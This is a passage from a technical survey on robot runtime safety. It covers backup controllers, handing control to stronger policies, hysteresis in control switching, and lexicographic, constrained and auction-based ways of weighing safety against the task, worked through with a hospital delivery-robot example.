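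In simulation, the researchers moved the gripper or an object, or knocked an object over, mostly around the moment of grasping. The VLA alone completed 56.3% of the tasks. With B2FF, it completed 74.0% if the researchers told the system when the disturbance had happened, but 64.4% if B2FF had to detect this itself, so more than half of the improvement depended on being told the timing. In 90 trials on a real robot, B2FF succeeded 61.1% of the time, more often than the VLA alone.

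The tests left out failures that the robot couldn't undo, such as physical damage or an object leaving the workspace. B2FF can't help if the VLA has misunderstood the task, because the images will show the wrong outcome.

### Calling a stronger policy

A robot can also hand control to a better policy, as *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) showed in simulation. The robot normally runs SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters. When a small network predicts failure from SmolVLA's internal activations, a version of π0.5 with 4.14 billion parameters temporarily takes over. This uses less computing power than running the larger policy all the time.

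Using the larger policy more often could help even if the alarms were useless. Chen therefore compared AEGIS with handovers that ignored the alarms, either with the same number and similar timing or at random steps. Each method faced the same 700 starting situations, in which SmolVLA alone failed 646 times and succeeded 54 times:

| Response | SmolVLA's failures recovered | SmolVLA's successes disrupted | Overall success |
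|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.7% |
| π0.5 takes over after an alarm (AEGIS) | 10.1% | 10 of 54 | 15.6% |
| Same number of handovers, ignoring alarms | 4.6% | 17 of 54 | 9.6% |
| Handovers at random steps | 5.1% | 10 of 54 | 11.0% |
| π0.5 throughout | 31.9% | – | 36.0% |
| Return to a checkpoint and replan | 15.5% | – | 20.5% |

The alarms helped choose better moments for a handover, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Chen ran 212 of the 700 situations more than once, sometimes with different outcomes. Across 2,000 random selections from these outcomes, the median advantage over the first kind of comparison handover was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 in the main result.

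AEGIS disrupted 18.5% of SmolVLA's successes and recovered only 10.1% of its failures. It still raised the overall success rate because SmolVLA failed so often. If both rates stayed the same, AEGIS would lower the success rate of any policy that failed less than about 65% of the time.

Returning to a checkpoint recovered more failures than calling the stronger policy. Chen describes the checkpoint method as rerunning SmolVLA, which would mean that retrying with the weak policy worked better than handing over to the strong one. However, the paper also attributes the result to running a strong policy, so it isn't clear what the comparison shows. Even π0.5 failed in 64% of the situations when it ran throughout, so a stronger policy can't replace a backup controller where safety matters.

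### Handing control back

Once the danger has passed, the backup controller has to return control without causing another alarm. Suppose the delivery robot is following a porter who walks at 1 m/s. The policy drives at 2 m/s, and the backup controller stops the robot whenever the gap is less than 3 m. If control also returns at 3 m, the porter quickly reopens the gap, the policy drives on, and the gap closes again. With ten checks per second, control could switch several times a second, and the robot would jerk along behind the porter.

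Sensor noise can also make control switch back and forth when nothing is moving. If the robot stands 3 m from a parked cart and its scanner is accurate to 0.2 m, readings that vary between 2.8 and 3.2 m could trigger these switches.

The usual cure is hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold for the return than for the takeover. With r for the estimated risk and r_low < r_high,

the backup takes over when r ≥ r_high, and the policy resumes when r < r_low.

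In the porter example, the backup could take over when the gap falls to 3 m and return control when it reaches 5 m. Ignoring the time it takes to change speed, the gap then grows from 3 to 5 m in two seconds and shrinks back in another two, so control switches only once every two seconds. Noise of 0.2 m is too small to cause extra switches.

A minimum holding time also limits switching. If the backup keeps control for at least three seconds, it can't take over more than once every three seconds. The holding time must apply only to the backup, because a policy guaranteed three seconds of control could collide with something during that time. A long hold can also do harm if the backup is the wrong controller for the situation. AEGIS combines a minimum holding time with a lower threshold for returning control. Its backup, π0.5, keeps control for at least 30 steps, and SmolVLA resumes only after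 the risk score has stayed below the lower threshold for the holding period.

The policy also needs a new plan when it restarts. A plan that the delivery robot made at 2 m/s may be dangerous after it has stopped, so Rewind-IL deletes old plans before restarting. AEGIS switches policies only at the end of a ten-action block, to avoid interrupting a movement. Chen notes that the arm could still jerk, because the two policies may produce different next actions.

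### Retraining the policy so that it needs fewer interventions

Hysteresis makes switching less frequent, but the porter's policy still drives at 2 m/s, so the robot keeps stopping and starting. Zhou and colleagues try to remove the cause by retraining the policy on data from the safety controller's interventions.

They first derive a limit on how much interventions can cost. Suppose each step of an episode has a cost between 0 and 1, and the original policy is the best one for the task. Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the chances that the safety controller intervenes at least once, twice and three times in an episode of H steps. The interventions then add at most

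ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

to the expected cost. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the added cost can grow with the square of the episode's length, but this can't happen under their own assumptions. In an episode of 100 steps, the total cost can't exceed about 100, and if ε₃ is above roughly 2%, the formula allows more than that. Their experiments are better evidence that interventions harm performance.

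The simplest repair runs the policy together with the safety controller, records every state and the command the robot executed there, and trains the policy to reproduce those commands. It repeats this until the safety controller no longer intervenes. But the policy may also learn the safety controller's clumsy driving. A second method adjusts the recorded runs before training, bringing their commands as close as possible to the original policy's while keeping every state safe.

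The researchers tested both methods on a simulated car in a roundabout with a patch of ice. If the car slid out of its lane, it had to return within five seconds, which it failed to do under the original policy.

| Controller | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no ice | 8.0 m/s | 7.1 m/s | 0.27 m |
| Original policy | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m |
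| Original policy with safety controller | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m |
| Simple repair | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m |
| Repair close to the original | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m |

The safety controller brought the car back into its lane but slowed it almost to a stop. The second repair also brought the car back, with hardly any loss of average speed and without interventions. When the researchers removed the ice, the car with the simple repair still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly left its lane, while the car with the second repair stayed in its lane. The researchers didn't move the ice elsewhere on the road, so the repaired policy may have learned only how to handle that one patch.

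Retraining a large policy can make it perform worse. Shin and colleagues trained their VLA on recovery attempts in three ways, but did not try the method that keeps the policy close to the original. On one set of tasks, the success rate without disturbances fell from 93.2% to between 66.0% and 79.0%, and the success rate with disturbances also fell.

A repaired policy still needs its monitor. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, each round of repair used 20 runs. A policy that needed an intervention in 14% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without one.

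## Ways to rank safety against the task

After an alarm, the delivery robot often has several possible responses, and the safer ones tend to take longer. When it meets the cart, for example, it could continue past it, slow down, take another corridor, or stop until somebody moves the cart. For each response a, p(a) is the chance of a violation and D(a) is the delay. If no response has both the lowest p(a) and the lowest D(a), the meta-reasoner needs a rule for comparing the responses.

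### Putting a price on a violation

The simplest rule converts a violation into seconds of delay. If one violation counts as much as w seconds, the robot picks

the a that minimises D(a) + w p(a).

This is a weighted sum. The test for whether a stop is worthwhile, q · r · H > C, works the same way but measures harm in resets. With invented estimates for the four responses, the totals at three different weights are:

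| Response | p | D | Total at w = 100 s | Total at w = 10,000 s | Total at w = 50,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4% | 0 s | 4 s | 400 s | 2,000 s |
| Slow down | 1% | 20 s | 21 s | 120 s | 520 s |
| Reroute | 0.8% | 90 s | 90.8 s | 170 s | 490 s |
| Stop | 0.2% | 300 s | 300.2 s | 320 s | 400 s |

The robot continues at the lowest weight, slows down at the middle one and stops at the highest. A weight of 10,000 s means the hospital would accept almost three hours of delay to prevent one violation.

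The choice switches from continuing to slowing down at a weight of about 667 s, and from slowing down to stopping at 35,000 s. At exactly 35,000 s, rerouting ties with slowing down and stopping, at 370 s each. At any other weight, one of the other responses is better. If rerouting took 95 s instead of 90 s, it wouldn't tie at any weight. A weighted sum can rule out a reasonable compromise like this at every weight, so a designer can't make the robot reroute here by adjusting w.

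### Limiting the risk

A designer can instead set the highest acceptable risk, δ, and let the robot save as much time as it can within that limit:

minimise D(a), subject to p(a) ≤ δ.

A limit of 1% rules out continuing, and the fastest remaining response is to slow down. With a limit of 0.9% the robot reroutes, and with 0.5% it stops. No response meets a limit of 0.1%, so the designers also have to specify what the robot should do in that case.

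A limit is easier to explain to a hospital than a weight, but a robot using one treats all responses with risks below the limit as equally safe. If a fifth response had a risk of 0.01% and a delay of 21 s, the robot would still slow down, taking a hundred times the risk to save one second.

A limit on the average risk over many deliveries can make a random choice better than a fixed one. With an average limit of 0.5%, the robot could stop every time, with a delay of 300 s per cart. But if it slowed down for a random 37.5% of carts and stopped for the rest, its average risk would be exactly 0.5% and its average delay only 195 s. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, note that the best policy under such a constraint may have to randomise and may depend on where the robot starts. A hospital might find it hard to justify the random choice to a visitor injured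 when the robot slowed down instead of stopping.

### Putting safety first

A strict priority order compares the responses on risk alone and looks at delay only to break ties. Researchers call it lexicographic, because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter that differs:

a beats b if p(a) < p(b), or if p(a) = p(b) and D(a) < D(b).

The robot stops, because 0.2% is the lowest risk available. Auto GCAS also has ranked requirements, although its developers put collision prevention last.

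The argument for a strict order is that the robot never accepts extra risk to save time, however much time it would save. A weighted sum always allows this trade if the time saved is large enough. Even if one violation counts as much as 50,000 s of task time, the robot would accept another 0.01 percentage points of risk to save more than five seconds.

Shakerinava and colleagues work out what someone must believe for a strict order to describe their preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of rational choice starts from four axioms about gambles. The first three are that a person can compare any two gambles, that the comparisons are transitive, and that mixing the same third gamble into both sides doesn't change which is better. The fourth, continuity, requires that, given a best, a middle and a worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good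 as the middle one. If these outcomes are a punctual delivery, a late delivery and a collision, continuity implies that a small enough chance of a collision is worth taking to be on time. Anyone who accepts all four axioms can express their preferences as a single number to maximise, such as a reward.

To describe someone who rejects that trade, Shakerinava and colleagues introduce an axiom called Safety First. Let o† be the unsafe outcome, and let x and y be any two gambles that cannot lead to it. Then for every ε > 0,

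ε o† + (1 − ε) x is worse than y.

Ranking safety strictly above the task violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. If the other three axioms hold, and continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, a person who ranks safety this way must compare gambles by the probability of staying safe and use everything else only to break ties. No single reward can represent these preferences over all possible gambles, however large the penalty for a violation. Even without continuity, finite problems with discounting still have one policy that is best from every starting state, and that policy can be deterministic.

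The proof shows what follows from a strict order, but not that anyone should accept Safety First. A hospital that accepted it would never let the robot leave its dock, since every delivery carries some chance of a collision. Shakerinava and colleagues write that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

The same problem arises in the corridor. If the risk of rerouting were 0.2001% instead of 0.8%, the robot would still stop, and wait another 210 s to prevent one violation in a million encounters. No monitor can estimate a risk that precisely, so estimation errors would often determine which response the robot chose. Estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so the delay would almost never affect the choice.

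### Allowing some slack

Slack is how much of a higher-ranked objective the robot may give up to improve a lower-ranked one. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), builds slack into a planning algorithm and tests it on semi-autonomous driving. Wray and colleagues argue that a strict order can be too rigid because it forbids trades such as accepting a minimal risk for a large cost reduction. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, by Wray and Zilberstein, extends the model to robots that can't fully observe their state.

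If p_min is the lowest risk that any response offers and η is the slack, the rule is to

minimise D(a), subject to p(a) ≤ p_min + η.

With a slack of 0.7 percentage points, the robot considers every response with a risk of up to 0.9%. Rerouting and stopping both qualify, and the robot reroutes because that is faster. With less than 0.6 points of slack it would stop, and with 0.8 it would slow down, as it does under a 1% limit. Slack and limits are also related more generally. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a result by Pineda and colleagues that a constrained problem can be recast as a sequence of lexicographic problems with slack.

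However, a fixed slack and a fixed limit behave differently when the situation changes. In a crowded corridor where every response is two percentage points riskier, no response meets a 1% limit, but the slack rule still picks rerouting, now at a 2.8% risk. The slack rule always gives the robot a response, but it doesn't cap the risk.

It can also make the robot take more risk when a response the robot wouldn't have chosen becomes unavailable. Suppose the robot is in a fire doorway, where it isn't allowed to stop. The lowest available risk is now 0.8%, so every response with a risk up to 1.5% qualifies, and the robot slows down instead of rerouting. A designer could prevent this by combining the slack with an absolute limit.

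Slack also adds up over a delivery. If the robot accepts 0.7 percentage points more risk of a violation than necessary at each of ten decisions, its total risk could end up about seven points higher.

### Learning a policy with ranked objectives

Ranking safety against the task is harder for a learned policy than comparing four listed responses, because the policy has to choose at every step and the risk of each action depends on what the policy does afterwards. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed two families of algorithms for this. One learns a separate value function Q_i for each objective. In each state it keeps the actions whose Q₁ is within a tolerance τ of the best, then, among those, the actions whose Q₂ is within τ of the best, and so on. An algorithm that Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published in 1998 is the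 special case where τ is zero. The other family trains a policy directly. It improves the second objective more slowly than the first, and adds a penalty that grows if the first objective gets worse.

The tolerance τ is the slack allowed at each step. The value-based method is guaranteed to find the strictly best policy only if τ is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which engineers usually can't know in advance. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that requiring τ to be this small effectively imposes a strict order. With a larger τ, the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, this limit is 100τ, so a designer who will accept at most 0.7 percentage points of added discounted risk overall can allow only 0.007 percentage points per step.

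Skalse and colleagues compared three of their algorithms with three constrained ones in simulation, running each ten times. In a grid world with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction 10% of the time, their value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward, which illustrates the objection to strict priority. However, their two policy-based algorithms matched most of the constrained ones on safety and earned more reward.

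In another test, a car had to cross a busy intersection and was penalized for each collision. With every algorithm, the car collided about as often as a random driver but learned to reach its destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the algorithms improve the second objective when the first is too hard. This would be dangerous in a real car, whose designers would want it to stay parked if it couldn't learn to avoid collisions. A priority order alone doesn't ensure that. The algorithms also don't keep the agent safe during training.

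*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids unsafe exploration by training a policy only on recordings. Training alternates between reducing the safety cost and increasing the reward. A penalty on the safety cost rises whenever the estimated cost exceeds a limit. Despite its name, the method is closer to a limit on risk than to a strict order, because any policy under the limit counts as safe. On the delivery robot, the method with a limit of 1% would correspond to slowing down.

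They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks in two sets, such as making a two-legged robot walk without exceeding a speed limit. LexiSafe and two of the five baselines stayed within the limit on every task. Costs here are fractions of the limit:

| Method | Reward, first set (5 tasks) | Cost, first set | Reward, second set (7 tasks) | Cost, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
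| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

LexiSafe had the highest reward, but on the first set its reward was only 0.02 above LSPC-O's, while its cost was more than four times as high. Whether it is the best method depends on the ranking rule. Yang and colleagues consider only whether the cost is below the limit, and by that standard LexiSafe ranks first. Under a strict order that compares average cost first, FISOR would rank first on both sets and LexiSafe would rank last of the three.

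### When two safety concerns conflict

Even when safety ranks above the task, designers must decide what the robot should do when it can reduce one danger only by increasing another. Suppose a porter is pushing a stretcher behind the delivery robot. If the robot brakes hard, it has a 0.1% chance of hitting the cart and a 2% chance of being hit by the stretcher. If it brakes gently, the chances are 0.2% and 0.1%. Under a strict order with the cart first, the robot brakes hard, and the total risk is about 2.1% instead of 0.3%. With the stretcher first, it brakes gently. It also brakes gently if the cart comes first with 0.1 percentage points of slack, or if the designers rank only the sum of the two chances.

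Adding the probabilities of two collisions makes sense only if both would do about the same harm. Otherwise the designers have to weigh or rank the collisions. A meta-reasoner can score each concern by its severity and its interference, which is how much addressing the concern would disrupt the task.

Yang and colleagues tested a version of LexiSafe on a simulated car with two ranked safety costs, one for crashing and one for speeding. They trained it once with crashing ranked first and once with speeding ranked first. Both times, training followed the ranking by bringing the top-ranked cost under its limit, then the other cost, and then raising the reward while both stayed under their limits. The ranking is meant for cases where the car can't meet both limits, but here it could, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles a conflict.

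They also tried a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for speeding and between 10 and 5,000 for crashing. None of these weights gave a satisfactory policy, and raising the weight on crashes didn't reliably reduce them. This is some evidence that weights are hard to tune when a policy learns from fixed recordings. It is weaker evidence against weighted sums in general, because the researchers varied only one of the two weights and tested one learning algorithm.

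### Changing the order with the context

The same ranking of objectives may not suit a whole building. The hospital could tell the robot to put safety first on the wards and speed first in a locked service tunnel. Choosing from the same four responses, the robot would stop on the ward but continue in the tunnel.

Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, formalise this with a map Z from states to contexts and a function f from contexts to orders. In state s, the robot follows

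the order f(Z(s)).

A state can belong to several contexts, for instance when a stretch of tunnel is also a building site. A second ranking, which orders the contexts, determines which one applies.

Their algorithm first computes a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere, then uses each policy only where its context applies. The combined policy can send the robot in circles. For example, the safest route from the ward to the pharmacy might lead through the tunnel, while the fastest route from the tunnel might lead back through the ward. Each policy would reach the pharmacy on its own, but a robot that switches between them at the tunnel door would go back and forth forever.

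To find such cycles, the algorithm assigns a value of 1 to the goal and 0 to every other state, then passes the goal's value backwards along the moves that the combined policy would make. Any state still at 0 has no path to the goal. The algorithm then recomputes the policy for the lowest-ranked context involved and any ranked below it, while keeping the actions in higher-ranked contexts fixed. If cycles remain, it also recomputes the policy for the next context up. According to Rustagi and colleagues, this procedure finds a cycle-free policy whenever one exists.

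They tested the algorithm on three simulated robots with 100 trials in each of several settings. These are the shares of trials in which the robot reached its goal:

| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined policy, cycles left in | 88.4% | 83.0% | 95.2% |
| Combined policy, cycles removed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cycles removed, context map learned from an expert | 97.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% |

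In the last row, the robot had to infer the map of contexts from ten expert runs, and mistakes in this map made the taxi perform much worse. The cycle check didn't catch these failures because it only tests whether the chance of reaching the goal is above zero.

Rustagi and colleagues also ran a small wheeled robot through five trials in a mock warehouse. It never reached the goal with the cycles left in, but once they were removed, it delivered its package and scored at least 0.9 out of 1 both for avoiding slippery tiles and for avoiding narrow corridors where people worked. These objectives concern damage and inconvenience, so the test gives little evidence of how contextual orders would handle the risk of injury. A context-dependent order also makes the context detector critical for safety, because if the delivery robot mistakes a ward for the tunnel, it will put speed first around patients.

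### Bidding for control

In an auction, each objective has its own policy, and the policy with the highest bid controls the robot for the next few steps. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, designed one in which urgency sets the bid. They measure urgency by the control gain,

G_i = V_i(win) − V_i(lose),

where V_i(win) is the reward that objective i can expect if its own policy takes control now, and V_i(lose) is the least it can expect if another policy does. A policy could win every auction by always bidding the maximum, so each bid carries a proportional penalty. In one version only the winner pays, and in the other every bidder does. When only the winner pays, the policy with the largest gain wins in any stable pattern of fixed bids, as long as its lead is large enough and the bids can go high enough.

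Suppose the delivery robot auctions control between two policies, one that minimises violations and would stop, and one that minimises delay and would continue. The designers still need a common unit to compare the bids. If a violation counts as 10,000 s of delay, the safety policy gains 3.8% × 10,000 = 380 s from winning and the delivery policy gains 300 s, so the safety policy wins and the robot stops. Below about 7,900 s per violation, the delivery policy wins and the robot continues at a 4% risk. The weighted sum picks slowing down at both 10,000 s and 7,000 s, but the auction never does, because neither policy proposes it.

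In an all-pay auction, the most urgent policy doesn't always win. Shabadi and Mallik prove that, with at least three policies, it gets control with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁), where G₁ is the largest gain and G₂ the second largest. If the delivery robot had a third policy with less to gain than the other two, its safety policy would win only 1 − 300/760 = 61% of the time, which is too low when the robot is about to hit somebody.

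In the main test, a simulated robot had to feed up to eight wandering cats before they disappeared, with one policy per cat. Its score, the number of cats fed minus the number missed, was 72.5 when every bidder was penalized for its bid and 49.4 when only the winner was. A single policy trained on the total reward scored −14.2 at best. The auction also kept working with up to 14 cats, since the system can add a copy of the policy for each new one. Without the penalty, every policy overbid and the score dropped.

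The experiments treated all the cats as equally important, so they didn't weigh safety against a task. Shabadi and Mallik suggest that future work add a priority order between types of objective, usually with safety first. They also acknowledge that the auction may send the robot to one urgent cat in a far corner while a group of less urgent cats goes unfed.

### Who sets the weights and the order

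None of these rules determines how much delay a hospital should accept to avoid a collision. Somebody has to decide that by choosing the weight, limit, order, slack or bidding unit. Rustagi and colleagues note that these choices often rest on the subjective judgement of domain experts and have ethical consequences. The people at risk of a collision may also differ from those affected by delay. For example, a slow delivery may harm a patient waiting for medicine, but a visitor in the corridor risks being hit and gains nothing from a fast delivery.

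Staff may find it easier to judge concrete cases than to name a weight. If they prefer slowing down to the other three responses, their choice implies a weight between 667 and 35,000 s per violation, and further cases could narrow the range. If they prefer rerouting, a weighted sum can match their choice only when rerouting ties exactly with another response, so the designers should use a limit or a priority order with slack instead.

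## How a meta-reasoner chooses while the robot keeps moving

The meta-reasoner can use weights, limits or a priority order to pick the best response for the delivery robot, but only if the robot knows what each response would lead to. In the corridor it often doesn't, because someone may have abandoned the cart or may be about to push it away. At 2 m/s, the robot gets two metres closer to the cart every second it spends finding out. The meta-reasoner therefore has to decide how long to spend choosing, and then choose with incomplete information.

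### A decision about decisions

*Metareasoning*, a manifesto for the field, describes three levels. At the ground level, the robot acts in the world. At the object level, a program such as a route planner works out what the robot should do. The meta-level controls that reasoning, for instance by deciding that a plan is good enough to carry out.

The meta-level has a decision problem of its own. Its state includes the robot's speed and surroundings, a belief about what has gone wrong, the time left before the robot must brake, and the best plan found so far. It has four kinds of action:

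| Choice | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Leave the policy in control | A collision, if the alarm was right |
| Adjust a parameter | Cut the top speed from 2 m/s to 1 m/s | A few seconds of delay |
| Hand over | Let another process steer past the cart | Delay, and harm if it is the wrong process |
| Think longer | Let the planner keep searching | The distance covered in the meantime |

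If J(s) is the lowest total cost the robot can expect from state s, and c(s, m) is the immediate cost of choice m, then

J(s) = min over m of { c(s, m) + E[J(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows. This assumes that delay and harm share a scale. If the designers prefer a priority order or a risk limit, they apply that rule to the same choices instead of taking the minimum. The term E[J(s′)] lets the meta-reasoner choose something that looks wasteful now, such as slowing down, because it leaves better choices for later.

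### Severity and interference

Several safety concerns can arise at once, and an adjustment that helps with one may make another worse. In *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Svegliato, Basich and colleagues (2022) divide the work among processes that run in parallel. A task process carries out the task, and each safety process addresses one concern and makes its own recommendations. A conflict resolver arbitrates between these recommendations. The system is designed to reduce both the severity of the safety concerns and the interference with the task. The researchers applied it to a simulated planetary rover.

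On the delivery robot, one safety process could deal with the cart ahead and another with the stretcher behind. Suppose each process rates every possible adjustment from 1 (no concern) to 4 (injury likely), and the designers rate interference from 0 to 3. With invented ratings:

| Adjustment | Severity, cart | Severity, stretcher | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 2 m/s | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slow to 1 m/s | 2 | 2 | 1 |
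| Slow and move left | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Acting alone, the cart process would brake hard and the stretcher process would keep the robot at 2 m/s. A simple conflict resolver could find the worst severity for each adjustment, keep the adjustments whose worst severity is lowest, and pick the one with the least interference. It would slow the robot to 1 m/s, which neither process would have chosen.

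This rule uses only the order of the ratings, so nobody has to say how much worse a 4 is than a 2. But each number has to mean the same thing in every process. If the engineers who built the stretcher process give a 3 to situations that the cart team would rate 2, the robot will favour the stretcher whenever the two conflict.

A faulty process can do more damage. Suppose a third process monitors the floor, and a failed sensor makes it rate every adjustment 4. The worst severity is now 4 in every row, so the meta-reasoner chooses by interference alone, and the robot keeps driving toward the cart at 2 m/s. The designers can prevent this by comparing the second-worst ratings when the worst ones tie. The meta-reasoner then again chooses to slow down, because slowing down has a second-worst rating of 2, while staying at 2 m/s has a second-worst rating of 4.

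### Choosing a process when the cause is uncertain

The ratings above assume that the robot knows what it is facing. Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, in *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, deal with the case where it doesn't. Their system was designed for a self-driving car whose navigation program assumes an empty road. An exception is anything that breaks this assumption, and a separate exception handler deals with each kind:

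- A static obstacle, such as a parked car, stays where it is. Its handler passes it immediately.
- A dynamic obstacle, such as a garbage truck, stops and goes. Its handler passes it cautiously.
- An erratic obstacle, such as an animal, is unpredictable. Its handler waits for it to move.

A fourth handler gives control to the human driver, and the system assumes that the driver can cope with anything.

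The meta-reasoner keeps a belief, which is a probability for normal operation and for each exception. It runs the navigation program for a fixed period if the belief clearly indicates normal driving. It runs the matching handler to completion if the belief indicates an obstacle. When the belief is unclear, the car can wait or edge forward to learn more, or call on the driver.

Mathematically, this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. Putting navigation and obstacle handling into one POMDP would make it unmanageable. Each obstacle problem has 40 states, so a map with 30 intersections and three types of obstacle has 30 × 40³ = 1.92 million. The meta-reasoner avoids this by ignoring how each process works inside. It describes a process p by four profiles:

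- the transition profile τ gives the chance of each next standard state, which in the car is how long it has been waiting;
- the exception profile ξ gives the chance that each exception is present afterwards;
- the cost profile ζ gives the expected cost of running the process;
- the indicator profile ι gives the chance of each signal that the process may send back, such as "still blocked".

With four waiting times and four possible exceptions (counting "no obstacle"), the meta-reasoner has only 16 states. After it runs process p and receives signal i, it updates its belief b by

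b′(s′, e′) ∝ ι(i | s′, e′) Σ τ(s′ | s, e) ξ(e′ | s, e) b(s, e),

where the sum runs over every earlier waiting time s and exception e, and ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

### When waiting is worth it

The same method works for the delivery robot when it has stopped behind the cart. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody has abandoned the cart and a 50% chance that a porter is about to take it away. In the second case, the porter has a 60% chance of taking it in any ten-second period. Overtaking an abandoned cart takes 20 seconds. If the porter starts pushing the cart while the robot is alongside, the robot has to back out and loses 200 seconds. Calling for help always takes 60 seconds.

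If the robot overtakes at once, it can expect to lose 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 200 = 110 seconds. Calling for help is better. But if it waits ten seconds and the cart is still there, the chance that the cart is abandoned rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 71%.

Each further wait raises this chance and costs up to ten more seconds:

| Ten-second waits before overtaking | Chance that a remaining cart is abandoned | Expected total delay |
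|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 110 s |
| 1 | 71% | 60 s |
| 2 | 86% | 43 s |
| 3 | 94% | 39 s |
| 4 | 98% | 41 s |

The robot should wait up to three times and then overtake. After the third wait, losing another ten seconds would be worse than acting with the remaining uncertainty. A rule that always picked the handler for the most likely exception could not produce this policy, because it would never make the robot wait just to gather information.

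### Results on the road

Svegliato, Wray and colleagues tested the car in simulation on a route with three obstacles of each type and three that it could not recognise. They added the handlers one at a time:

| Handlers available | Obstacles that stopped the car or caused a collision | Share of time driving autonomously | Transfers to the driver | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
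| Driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 s |
| Driver, static | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 s |
| Driver, static, dynamic | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 s |
| All four | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 s |

Avoiding a transfer of control to the driver saved about 17 seconds. A safe handover took 8 seconds. If it took that long in each direction, handovers account for about 16 seconds of the saving, and hardly any of it came from faster manoeuvres.

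The column of zeros is weaker evidence than it looks because a car that assumes an empty road is an easy baseline to beat, and the driver was assumed to be able to handle every obstacle. Svegliato and colleagues do not report how often the belief was wrong, or compare their method with a simple rule such as always waiting five seconds. They also drove a prototype on a real road past a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian, but give no figures for that test.

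They prove that the vehicle is "robust", by which they mean that some handler is guaranteed to deal with any exception that arises. The proof assumes that the car can stop and wait until the obstacle no longer blocks it. An obstacle that never moves would break that assumption, unless the lane beside it opens. The proof also covers only obstacles that the car can detect and identify.

The meta-reasoner gets control back only when the navigation program's fixed period ends or a handler finishes. If the delivery robot used a period of one second, it would travel 2 m between decisions, which is also its stopping distance. If a cart starts rolling when a handler has steered the robot halfway past it, the handler has to detect the movement itself. A belief-based meta-reasoner therefore can't replace a monitor that checks every command.

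### Learning when to take over

A program can also learn the meta-level decision by trial and error. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an aircraft with an unverified autopilot and a verified recovery controller. The recovery controller is safe but likely to disrupt the mission, so the aircraft shouldn't use it constantly. They modeled the decision of when to switch between the two as a Markov decision process and trained a meta-controller with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, it consistently did better than a hand-designed switching rule.

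Reinforcement learning suits this problem because a takeover affects everything that follows it. A hand-written rule might trigger a takeover below 3 m, whereas a learned one can account for speed, wind and the autopilot's behavior together. However, the designers still choose the reward, including how heavily it penalizes a violation. If the penalty is 1,000 for a crash and 10 for a takeover, the meta-controller learns to take over only when doing so lowers the chance of a crash by more than 1 percentage point. If the penalty for a takeover is 100, that threshold rises to 10 points.

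The meta-controller may also learn to exploit inaccuracies in a simulator. If simulated gusts never last longer than two seconds, it may learn to wait for them to pass, and then do the same in a real storm, where gusts can last longer.

### Making time to think

Each of these choices takes time to compute. Suppose the delivery robot detects the cart 5 m away while driving at 2 m/s. It needs 2 m to stop, so it can drive 3 m, or 1.5 seconds, before it must brake. A planner that needs 2.5 seconds to find a way around the cart is too slow.

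The robot can get more time by slowing down first. Its brakes take half a second to engage, during which it covers 1 m. Slowing from 2 to 1 m/s takes another half-second and 0.75 m. One second has passed and the cart is 3.25 m away. At 1 m/s the robot needs only 0.75 m to stop, so it can drive another 2.5 m, which takes 2.5 seconds. The planner has 3.5 seconds in total, one second more than it needs.

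For any lower speed v, the same steps give the time until the robot must brake to a stop:

T(v) = 1 + 3/v − v/2

| Speed while planning | Time available |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.5 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.25 s |
| 1 m/s | 3.5 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 6.75 s |
| Standing still | No limit |

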